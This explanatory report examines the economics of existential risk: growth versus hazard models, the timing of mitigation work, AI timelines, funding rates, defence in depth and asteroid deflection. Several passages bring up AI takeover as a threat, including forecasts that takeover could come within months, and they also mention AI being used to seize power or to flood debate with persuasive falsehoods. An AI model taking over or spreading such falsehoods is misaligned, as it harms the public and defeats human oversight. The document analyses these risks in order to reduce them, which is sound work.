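Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because the hazard rate never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the spread of dangerous biology again. If the world repeated that century often enough, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

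### Danger that comes from the experiments

When danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, the effect of speed depends on the exponent ζ in the earlier formula, δ = Ȧ^ζ × f(A). The table shows what happens if people make the same technological progress twice as fast.

| ζ | Hazard per year | Cumulative risk over the same progress | Two risky experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
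| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | Only the time spent at each level matters |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | Safer together than in sequence |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged | Equally risky either way |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | Riskier together than in sequence |
| 2 | 4 times | Doubled | Much riskier together |

The value might be below 1 for two experiments at a test site that is dangerous for as long as it stays open, since running them together lets the site close sooner. It is 1 for unrelated experiments. It could plausibly be above 1 when the same few experts have to watch both experiments, or when running the first one alone would have taught people how to run the second safely.

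Popular accounts of the paper sometimes miss this distinction. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, supposes that safe AI will take ten steps, and reasons that taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the time exposed to the risks. That is right if the danger comes from living with the systems between steps. If the danger comes from the steps themselves, the total risk is the same at either speed when ζ is 1, and higher on the five-year schedule when ζ is above 1.

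### Why a halt differs from a slowdown

When all the danger comes from experiments, a complete halt is the safest option. A slowdown may not help, because slow progress still reaches every experiment eventually. In the "Russian roulette" model, where ζ is 1, Jones finds that halting technology at some finite level and living on what people already have can be best.

Most of the world's danger does not come purely from experiments, though, and any state risk changes the result. Let s be the state hazard per year and c the transition hazard per year at today's speed. If people move at v times today's speed, the risk per unit of progress is

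s/v + c × v^(ζ−1)

A very low speed makes the first term very large. If ζ is above 1, a very high speed makes the second term very large, so the best speed is somewhere in between. When ζ is 2, the best speed is the one at which the two yearly hazards are equal. Suppose the state hazard today is 0.1% a year and the transition hazard is 0.4%. Halving the speed lowers the risk of covering a year's worth of today's progress from 0.5% to 0.4%. Halving it again brings the risk back to 0.5%, because people then spend four times as long in the dangerous condition as they would at today's speed.

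Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main conclusion, according to the abstract of the paper's December 2025 revision, is that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They see no conflict between prosperity and survival below that rate. In a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, they add that the best rate can be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

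According to the blog, slowing technological progress usually makes the failure of civilisation more likely. But the revised result supports this only if progress is now slower than the best speed. In the example above, it is twice as fast. Nobody has measured ζ or the split between state and transition hazard for technology as a whole, so we cannot use the model alone to determine whether progress is now faster or slower than the best speed.

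### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Any of this helps only if the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because safety is a luxury. Poor people accept dangerous work and dirty air for income, while richer people pay to avoid them. As a result, pollution rises and then falls as societies grow richer, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. On their account, existential risk would follow the same pattern. This is an economic argument for the time of perils hypothesis, though Thorstad remains unpersuaded.

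In the model, a planner chooses the fraction x of possible consumption that people keep, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process. Consumption is A × x, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard, α measures how much technology raises it, and β measures how much consuming less lowers it. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if people held their consumption steady and spent all further gains on safety.

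At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people value extra consumption highly, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption adds less to well-being and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The fall in the hazard depends on γ (gamma), the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the planner never spends enough on safety to keep cumulative risk finite. Much of the economic evidence is consistent with a γ above 1.

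The paper's example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses a growth rate of 2% a year and a γ of 1.5. The hazard rate reaches 0.1% a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2050, and then declines slowly, eventually by about 0.4% a year, so that it takes more than 170 years to halve. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. In this model, growth that gradually slows can be too slow for humanity to have any chance of lasting. With these numbers, if technology grew only as a power of time, that power would have to be greater than five.

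Now suppose technology leaps forward by ten years today. The world skips the hazard of the coming decade and continues from there. That hazard adds up to

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

so the chance of survival rises by a factor of about 1.011, from 65% to 65.7%. This is a small gain for a jump that makes the world 22% richer overnight. A lasting cut of less than 3% in the hazard rate would achieve as much, and a lasting cut of a tenth would add nearly three percentage points.

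The leap also raises the chance of catastrophe in the next fifteen years, from 1.7% to 2.1% on the same numbers, because the world reaches the years around the peak sooner. Concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down even where concern for the long term is a reason to speed it up, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe in their slides. Bostrom's calculation for people alive today favoured faster progress because he counted a cure for ageing among the benefits.

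Rapid experimentation is also less of a problem when a planner responds to danger. Once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total transition risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the paper's example. If two experiments run at once, one sacrifice of consumption can protect against both. For example, one system that monitors wastewater for new diseases covers every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates this benefit, so the figure of 5 deserves little weight.

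### When protection does not keep up

The paper itself includes a counterexample. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where x now reflects the effect of all safeguards that improve with time but do not depend on how fast A advances. Suppose x falls as 1/(1 + t)², while dangerous technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k. Cumulative risk is then the integral of (1 + t)^(k−2), which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The chance of survival is 37% if dangerous technology does not advance (k = 0), 14% at k = 0.5, and zero from k = 1 upwards. Faster progress lowers the chance of survival here because the safeguards do not improve any faster, so halting is the safest choice.

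Some protection probably takes time to develop, and faster technological progress does not speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which requires scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting. Some side effects appear only with time, however widely people use the technology, and laws and institutions take time to build. If scaling up cannot be reversed, going slowly preserves the option of stopping when bad news arrives. They show that when a regulator does not know how a firm learns, the policy that gives society the best guarantee is a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

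Protection can also fall behind because nobody chooses x for the world as a whole. Carl Shulman criticised the theory on these grounds after Aschenbrenner posted an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the EA Forum. Countries develop dangerous weapons partly because they fear being conquered by a rival that has them, and getting richer doesn't necessarily remove that fear. Growth may even increase the danger by giving both sides more to spend on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were getting richer throughout the decades in which the world's nuclear arsenals grew to their Cold War peak, and the deepest cuts came when the two countries' rivalry eased.

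Arms races are a serious objection to the Kuznets curve. A planner who weighs consumption against safety can increase safety by consuming less, but a country in an arms race must also weigh the risk of defeat, and its restraint protects nobody if its rival continues. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged in his 2019 draft that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if a larger economy makes the world much more dangerous and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns.

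Ordinary politics also underfunds safety. In a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh describes extinction risk as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Companies profit from capability, but most of the benefits of defence go to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Leigh cites a 2025 paper by Jones in which spending 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk can be worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations. In Jones's main "selfish" case, the figure is above 8%.

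Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting, since wealth makes safety easier to afford. Weak policy alone doesn't necessarily make acceleration harmful. If governments always buy half the safety they should but buy more as they get richer, faster growth still makes the safer years come sooner. The result reverses when acceleration widens the gap between danger and protection, as it can during an arms race.

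### Whether the gains justify the danger

Jones's 2024 paper on AI, which weighs faster growth against extinction risk, also has ζ equal to 1. Jones finds that even unlimited wealth may not justify that risk unless AI also lengthens lives.

This is again because of γ, which puts a ceiling on the well-being that consumption can provide when it is above 1. Suppose people today consume nine times the amount at which life would be barely worth living, roughly as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. If γ is 1.5, they already have two-thirds of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them, so they should refuse a one-off gamble on unlimited wealth if the chance of extinction is above one in three. If the gamble offers a tenfold rise in consumption instead, the limit is about one in four. If γ is 2, the limit for unlimited wealth drops to one in nine.

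*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a harsher case, in which AI keeps raising consumption, the extinction hazard rises with consumption, and nobody reduces that hazard. When γ is above 1, the planner in the model accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth, because consumption keeps adding to the danger long after it has stopped adding much to well-being. When γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and faster growth makes the planner more willing to take it.

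If extra wealth matters less and less to people, they have little reason to gamble their lives for more of it and more reason to spend it on safety. The same fact therefore supports both caution and optimism. The models' conclusions differ largely because Growiec and Prettner's hazard rises with no safety policy to restrain it, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner keeps buying protection. In their revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also object that much of this literature assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. If the present level of technology already carries a state risk, refusing the gamble is dangerous too, which raises the acceptable risk of going ahead.

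### Changing the order of progress

All the results about acceleration assume that technologies speed up or slow down together. In practice, people can often speed up some and slow others, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. They think this may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research.

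A simple model shows how much the balance between danger and protection can matter. In it, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and changes in proportion to dangerous capability divided by protective capability. If protection grows faster than danger, the cumulative risk is 0.001 divided by the difference between the two growth rates.

| | Danger grows | Protection grows | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
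|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% a year | 3% a year | 90% |
| Both half as fast again | 3% | 4.5% | 94% |
| Both at half speed | 1% | 1.5% | 82% |
| Only danger speeds up | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Only protection speeds up | 2% | 4% | 95% |
| Only danger slows down | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| Only danger stops | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Both stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows reproduce the case for acceleration, and the fourth reproduces the counterexample. Slowing danger by one percentage point does exactly as much good as speeding up protection by one point. The last two rows show why the word "pause" needs care. Halting dangerous work is the best option in the table if protective work continues, but one of the two worst if protective work stops too.

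Speeding up protection is usually easier to agree on than slowing down dangerous technology, because nobody has to give up a technology they want. On public support for science, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests directing effort towards goals other than speeding science up, without trying to slow it down. It also argues that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

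The same research often produces both protection and danger. Vaccine designers need much of the biology that a weapon-maker would use, and a method for making an AI system follow instructions also makes the system more useful to a careless owner. Slowing research in a dangerous field can therefore delay defences against its risks, and funding those defences can make the risks arrive sooner.

The strategy also depends on whether protective research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory whose development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. One proposed rule would raise safety research from 5% to 25% of the laboratory's computing power and cut research on stronger systems from 50% to under 8%, which extends development to 30 months. Across ten sets of assumptions in which safety research has some effect, the rule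 lowers the chance of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points. If safety research has no effect, the rule raises the chance by about 5 points, because the delay only adds state risk.

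## When to do which work

Whoever supplies the people and money for protective work has to decide what to do this year and what to leave for later. Work on a danger that is decades away may turn out to address the wrong problem. But some work takes so long that it has to start well before anyone can see the danger clearly.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. One reason he gives for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another danger was larger, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools.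 Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Four other considerations favour starting early. One is course setting, which means checking whether current efforts are heading in the right direction. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs generalists, it wastes more effort each year until it changes course. Another is self-improvement, meaning any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, a network of political contacts or a lower risk that the organisation collapses. Gains made earlier benefit more years of work.

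Growth increases how much work people can do later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to the cause can increase the available labour much faster, until most easily interested people have joined. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

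The last consideration is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. A research programme with six consecutive two-year stages takes twelve years, and hiring more people in the tenth year will not shorten it. Ord was least sure about this consideration because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Poor foresight matters least for general resources such as money, supporters and influence, because people can later direct them to whichever danger proves most important. Ord therefore recommended building those resources and setting the course first, and leaving most of the specific research until later. He allowed some exceptions, because a little early research can show whether a danger is real and make a field respectable enough to attract academics.

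Ord's timetable relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years. Some of the early work on growth has succeeded. AI governance, a field that the political scientist Allan Dafoe was still trying to found around 2016, now has hundreds of practitioners. But if the shortest current forecasts are right, the long period of specialist research that was supposed to come at the end will last only a few years. Ord's ordering made sense given his forecast, but it left little protection if human-level AI arrived sooner.

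### Dangers that may come early

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a reason to do more research on that specific danger now. If it comes early, only the people working today can help, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total work than if many others had decades to add to it. An extra year of work usually achieves most where little has been done, so early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify.

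He applied this to AI by comparing two cases. In the "soon" case, S, human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" case, L, it arrives in the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, he expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The benefit of one more unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will have received by the time people need the answer. The value v of a unit of work on each case therefore compares as

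v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the case, and n allows for nearsightedness by measuring how well aimed today's work is. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. The last row of the table uses h, the work already done on each case, which matters in a different model.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
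| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Aim, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. A unit of work on the soon case is worth about three times as much as one on the later case, although the soon case is less than a quarter as likely.

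That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite, that all work attracts more work and each field grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1% to a field today then leaves it 1% larger in every later year. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work is equally useful whether the field is large or small, so the crowd of later researchers no longer dilutes today's contribution. What counts is how small the field is now:

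v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) ≈ 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66

On this model, work on the later case is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that work on late scenarios is useful mainly for the further work it attracts.

The numbers deserve little confidence. The direct-work model gives 0.12 if we take the lowest guess in every row and 153 if we take the highest. The result also depends on assuming that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. If it rose with the square root instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the ratio would be 1.04, which favours neither case. The model therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a low probability of early arrival is not enough to justify ignoring that possibility.

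Ord treated nearsightedness as a reason to postpone work on a distant danger, while the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* treats it as a reason to work on near dangers today. The two uses are consistent because people do better work on a danger when it is close.

### Planning for an unknown date

Ord returned to the subject in 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he describes as AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after the time of writing.

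He thinks everyone's forecast should be similarly broad, since well-informed experts disagree and nobody has good grounds to dismiss half of them. Many of these experts are also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His 80% interval stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. A minister who hears only "2028" or "2030" will plan for too narrow a range of dates.

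Ord wants governments, universities and charities to give the early arrival of transformative AI more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He worries that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone further and are betting on an early date. They may be neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

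A late transition would also happen under different conditions. By 2035, today's leading AI companies might have collapsed, export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and high unemployment might have made voters much more supportive of regulation. Plans that depend on particular companies or officials would then be less useful, while ideas that seem politically impossible now may become practical.

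*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's view from July, when his median was still 2038. A five-year project that could otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one would still be the better choice if the chance of early AI halved its value. Ord argues that individuals can specialise as long as the community as a whole covers every plausible date. In his view, people who can do something useful now should do it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution should stay with it.

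### The case for the next few years

The evidence from 2026 mostly points to earlier dates than Ord's. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, made only small changes. It put AI progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development that Kokotajlo co-wrote.

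METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

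Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but notes that many sceptics remain. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

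Ord's estimate of one in five for the next five years now looks low. If the chance is really 60%, a five-year project keeps only 40% of its expected value, so it has to be 2.5 times as good as the best quick alternative, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's figure. Many books and doctorates would fail that test, but a treaty or a new institution might still pass it. Lifland and Christiano want a pause in AI development, which would give slow projects more time to produce results.

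A person choosing what to work on must also consider how much they could achieve in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The risk of AI takeover is higher and more neglected if automation comes early, but a later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem.

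They also ask how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. They roughly estimate that it would be 30 to 50% better with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. They recommend that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year. For people trying to improve the world after a safe transition, they recommend focusing on even later dates.

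State risk counts only slightly against late dates in MacAskill and Taylor's estimates. They put the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and wars, at 97% and 98.5% if the date is 2027, and at 95% and 95.5% if it is 2045, a drop of two or three percentage points. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their split between researchers and funders is more useful than their totals.

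### Problems that better helpers could solve

If advanced AI will soon do research better than people can, some of today's work may be unnecessary. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that this is true for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand is useful only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

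Leaving a problem to superintelligent AI works only if the AI has the right aims, is controlled by the right people, and arrives before the problem does its damage. Some problems will probably come first. A politician or company boss might use less advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance of power. AI could also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone has AI good enough to deal with them.

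Other problems may arise late but be solvable only early. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways this early opportunity can be lost.

Early rules can set precedents. Countries are now settling the norms for autonomous weapons, and according to the paper, important agreements on outer space are likely by about 2027. The last major space agreement has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so a careless new rule could still apply when companies can mine asteroids.

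Some processes take years, however good the advice is. Countries have to negotiate treaties, and officials have to learn enough to judge what an AI tells them. Elected leaders serve fixed terms, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected several years earlier.

Finally, people may agree to share power only while they do not know who will have it. If the United States and China each fear losing the race to superintelligence, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The argument therefore holds only if the winner can be bound to the agreement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say is possible "in principle at least".

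People can also gain time to use new help before a problem arrives, either by delaying the problem or by getting the help sooner. For example, an agreement not to send probes beyond the solar system would give society time to consult better advisers before anyone claims other stars. Collecting good data, or removing rules that stop officials from using secure AI systems, would make useful help available sooner. Even a few months could matter if change is very fast.

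The plan also assumes that AI companies will use their AI helpers for safety work. In an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin points out that these companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety at the critical time, but none has committed to a particular share. Competition will be fiercest then, so getting companies to commit to a specific share is one of the things that must be done now.

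Leaving work on a state risk to successors means accepting the hazard in the meantime. At Ord's figure of one in a million per century, 20 more years of asteroid risk amount to about one in five million, so it makes sense to leave most of the remaining problem to more capable successors. Nuclear war is poorly suited to this delay, because the superforecasters' rate implies a chance of more than 1% that a war kills a tenth of humanity during those 20 years.

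### How fast to spend the money

Funders face the same choice in a simpler form, because money they don't spend earns interest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder trying to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some capital on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence gets more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first spending adds little, the next adds a lot, and further spending adds little again.

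They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, funders concerned with AI risk spent at most 3%. The approximate averages for 2022 to 2030 were:

| Median date for AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

The difficulty of the problem has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows. If AGI is near and success is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If AGI is far off and success is hard, the funder should save until it has enough money to get there. Earlier modelling favoured slower spending. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never rose above 5% a year, even for early AGI dates.

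Cook and Corlouer's model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook supplied the estimates, spending as little as five minutes on some of them. Readers on the EA Forum objected that a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes was too high, and one found it odd that spending sometimes peaked after the most likely date for AGI. The model also mostly ignores safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

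Saving also carries the risk of losing the money before it is spent. Their estimate of $32.3 billion in wealth available to effective altruism included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. With hindsight, the 2030 row also looks the most relevant. Nobody could have known that in 2022, but the funders' rate of 3% was below every figure in the table.

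### One unit of effort on each kind of danger

This example compares a steady danger with a transition that carries about the same total risk. The steady danger has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 50 years, or about 5% in all. The transition carries a 5% risk whenever it happens. It has a 20% chance of happening 5 years from now, a 40% chance of happening 15 years from now, and a 40% chance of happening 50 years from now. These probabilities are a crude version of Ord's forecast.

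Suppose that a unit of work on the steady danger lowers its hazard by 1% for ten years, after which equipment breaks and agreements lapse. It removes

0.1% × 1% × 10 = 0.01%, or 0.01 percentage points of risk

For the transition, work accumulates until the date arrives, and Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule applies. A unit would cut the step risk by 1% if the transition came today, and by less if other people add more work first. If the total grows by about 10% a year, it will be 1.65 times today's level in 5 years, 4.5 times in 15 years and 148 times in 50 years. To allow for nearsightedness, count work at full value when the transition is 5 years away, at half value when it is 15 years away, and at a tenth when it is 40 years away or more. A unit of work today then removes

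5% × 1% × (0.2/1.65 + 0.4 × 0.5/4.5 + 0.4 × 0.1/148) ≈ 0.0083%

Almost three-quarters of that comes from the five-year case, which has only a 20% probability. The table compares this with the same unit of work done ten years from now. In its last row, the probability of the five-year case rises to 60%, with 30% for the 15-year case and 10% for the 50-year case.

| | Risk removed by a unit now | By a unit in ten years | Units needed in ten years to match one now |
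|---|---|---|---|
| Steady danger | 0.0100 points | 0.0099 | 1.01 |
| Transition, 20% chance of coming in 5 years | 0.0083 | 0.0045 | 1.9 |
| Transition, 60% chance of coming in 5 years | 0.0199 | 0.0034 | 5.9 |

A funder who invests instead of paying for immediate work needs almost no growth to break even on the steady danger. To break even on the transition, the investment must grow by about 6% a year in the middle row and nearly 20% in the bottom row. Few investments grow by 20% a year for a decade, though a young movement might.

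The row for the steady danger is accurate only if other people maintain the existing protection. If every funder saved for ten years, the hazard would rise as that protection wore out, and work done during those years would become more valuable than the same amount done afterwards. Covering all 50 years also means doing the same work five times, while preparation for the transition has to be ready only once, but on an unknown date.

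## Institutions for dangers that persist

A standing institution loses much of its value if its funding is intermittent. Suppose a programme halves a danger whenever governments fund it, but they fund it only half the time. It then removes a quarter of the cumulative risk, and probably less, because trained staff leave and equipment decays during the gaps. The institution therefore needs a budget that does not depend on recent news coverage.

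The body also has to watch the danger continuously, because the hazard can jump within days, as it did in October 1962. There may be little time to act after a warning, so people have to rehearse the response. Cumulative risk grows without limit at any constant hazard, so the body also needs a programme to lower the hazard further or end the exposure.

Smallpox is the best example of an exit from sustained management. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and countries then stopped vaccinating. One American and one Russian laboratory still keep the virus. Exits like this put the people who achieve them out of work, which is a reason to have someone outside the institution set its targets.

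### Three layers that multiply

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe, once started, grows to a global scale. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe kills everyone or stops the survivors from ever recovering. To cause extinction, a danger has to get through all three, so its probability is

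p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

For a state risk, c, the chance that a catastrophe starts, can be a yearly rate. If that rate is 1%, 20% of catastrophes become global and 5% of those end in extinction, the hazard is 0.01% a year. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the hazard, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which number they can halve the most times with the money they have, instead of comparing reductions in percentage points.

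Spreading the money usually works best because each layer gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. Suppose the first halving of risk in any layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. A budget of $7 billion spent on a single layer buys three halvings and leaves an eighth of the risk. The same money spread over all three layers buys five halvings and leaves one thirty-second. With only $1 billion to spend, spreading has no advantage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise recommend defence in depth only for fairly large budgets.

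The layers also differ between dangers, mainly because of how the damage grows.

| Danger | How the damage grows | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Global at once | Find it and deflect it | Almost nothing | Food that needs little sunlight |
| Nuclear war | In a few large jumps | Hotlines, treaties, safer alert procedures | Stop the exchange after the first weapons | Food stocks, scattered survivors |
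| Pandemic | In many small steps | Laboratory safety, control of dangerous materials | Detection, quarantine, vaccines | Isolated communities, shelters |

For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and hardly anyone could lower it, so the money should go to the other two layers. A pandemic grows through many small steps, which leaves many chances to interrupt it.

Multiplying the three numbers is always correct, because each is conditional on the one before. But a single event can weaken every layer at once. Suppose one year in ten is bad, because of a war or an economic collapse, and each number doubles in a bad year. The risk in a bad year is then eight times its normal level, and bad years account for 47% of all the risk. Protection that works only while governments are solvent and talking to each other would leave nearly half the risk in place. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions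 like war and economic collapse risk factors, and leave open whether reducing them does more good than working on any particular danger.

Their framework covers only extinction. A government that also cares about disasters that kill millions should give more weight to prevention and response, since much of the resilience layer matters only after most people have died.

### Planetary defence

Protection against asteroids comes closest to having everything a state risk requires. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. NASA reached that target around 2010. A 2005 law set a harder target of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found only about 40% by then. NASA's yearly spending on planetary defence has grown from about $4 million in the late 2000s to more than $200 million,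 much of it for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope planned for launch in 2027.

In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless moonlet about 150 metres across that circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. The mission cost around $325 million. NASA had set 73 seconds as the smallest change in the moonlet's orbital period that would count as a success, and the impact shortened the period by 33 minutes. Rubble flying off the surface gave an extra push, and the collision also slightly changed the moonlet's path around the sun, according to ABC News' *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA* (2026). The European Space Agency's *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission* (2026) notes that Dimorphos is the first object in the Solar System whose orbit people have altered. The agency's Hera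 spacecraft is now studying the site from 25 to 30 kilometres away. Its inspection matters because an asteroid's mass and structure affect how far a given impact moves it, and the next target may be built differently.

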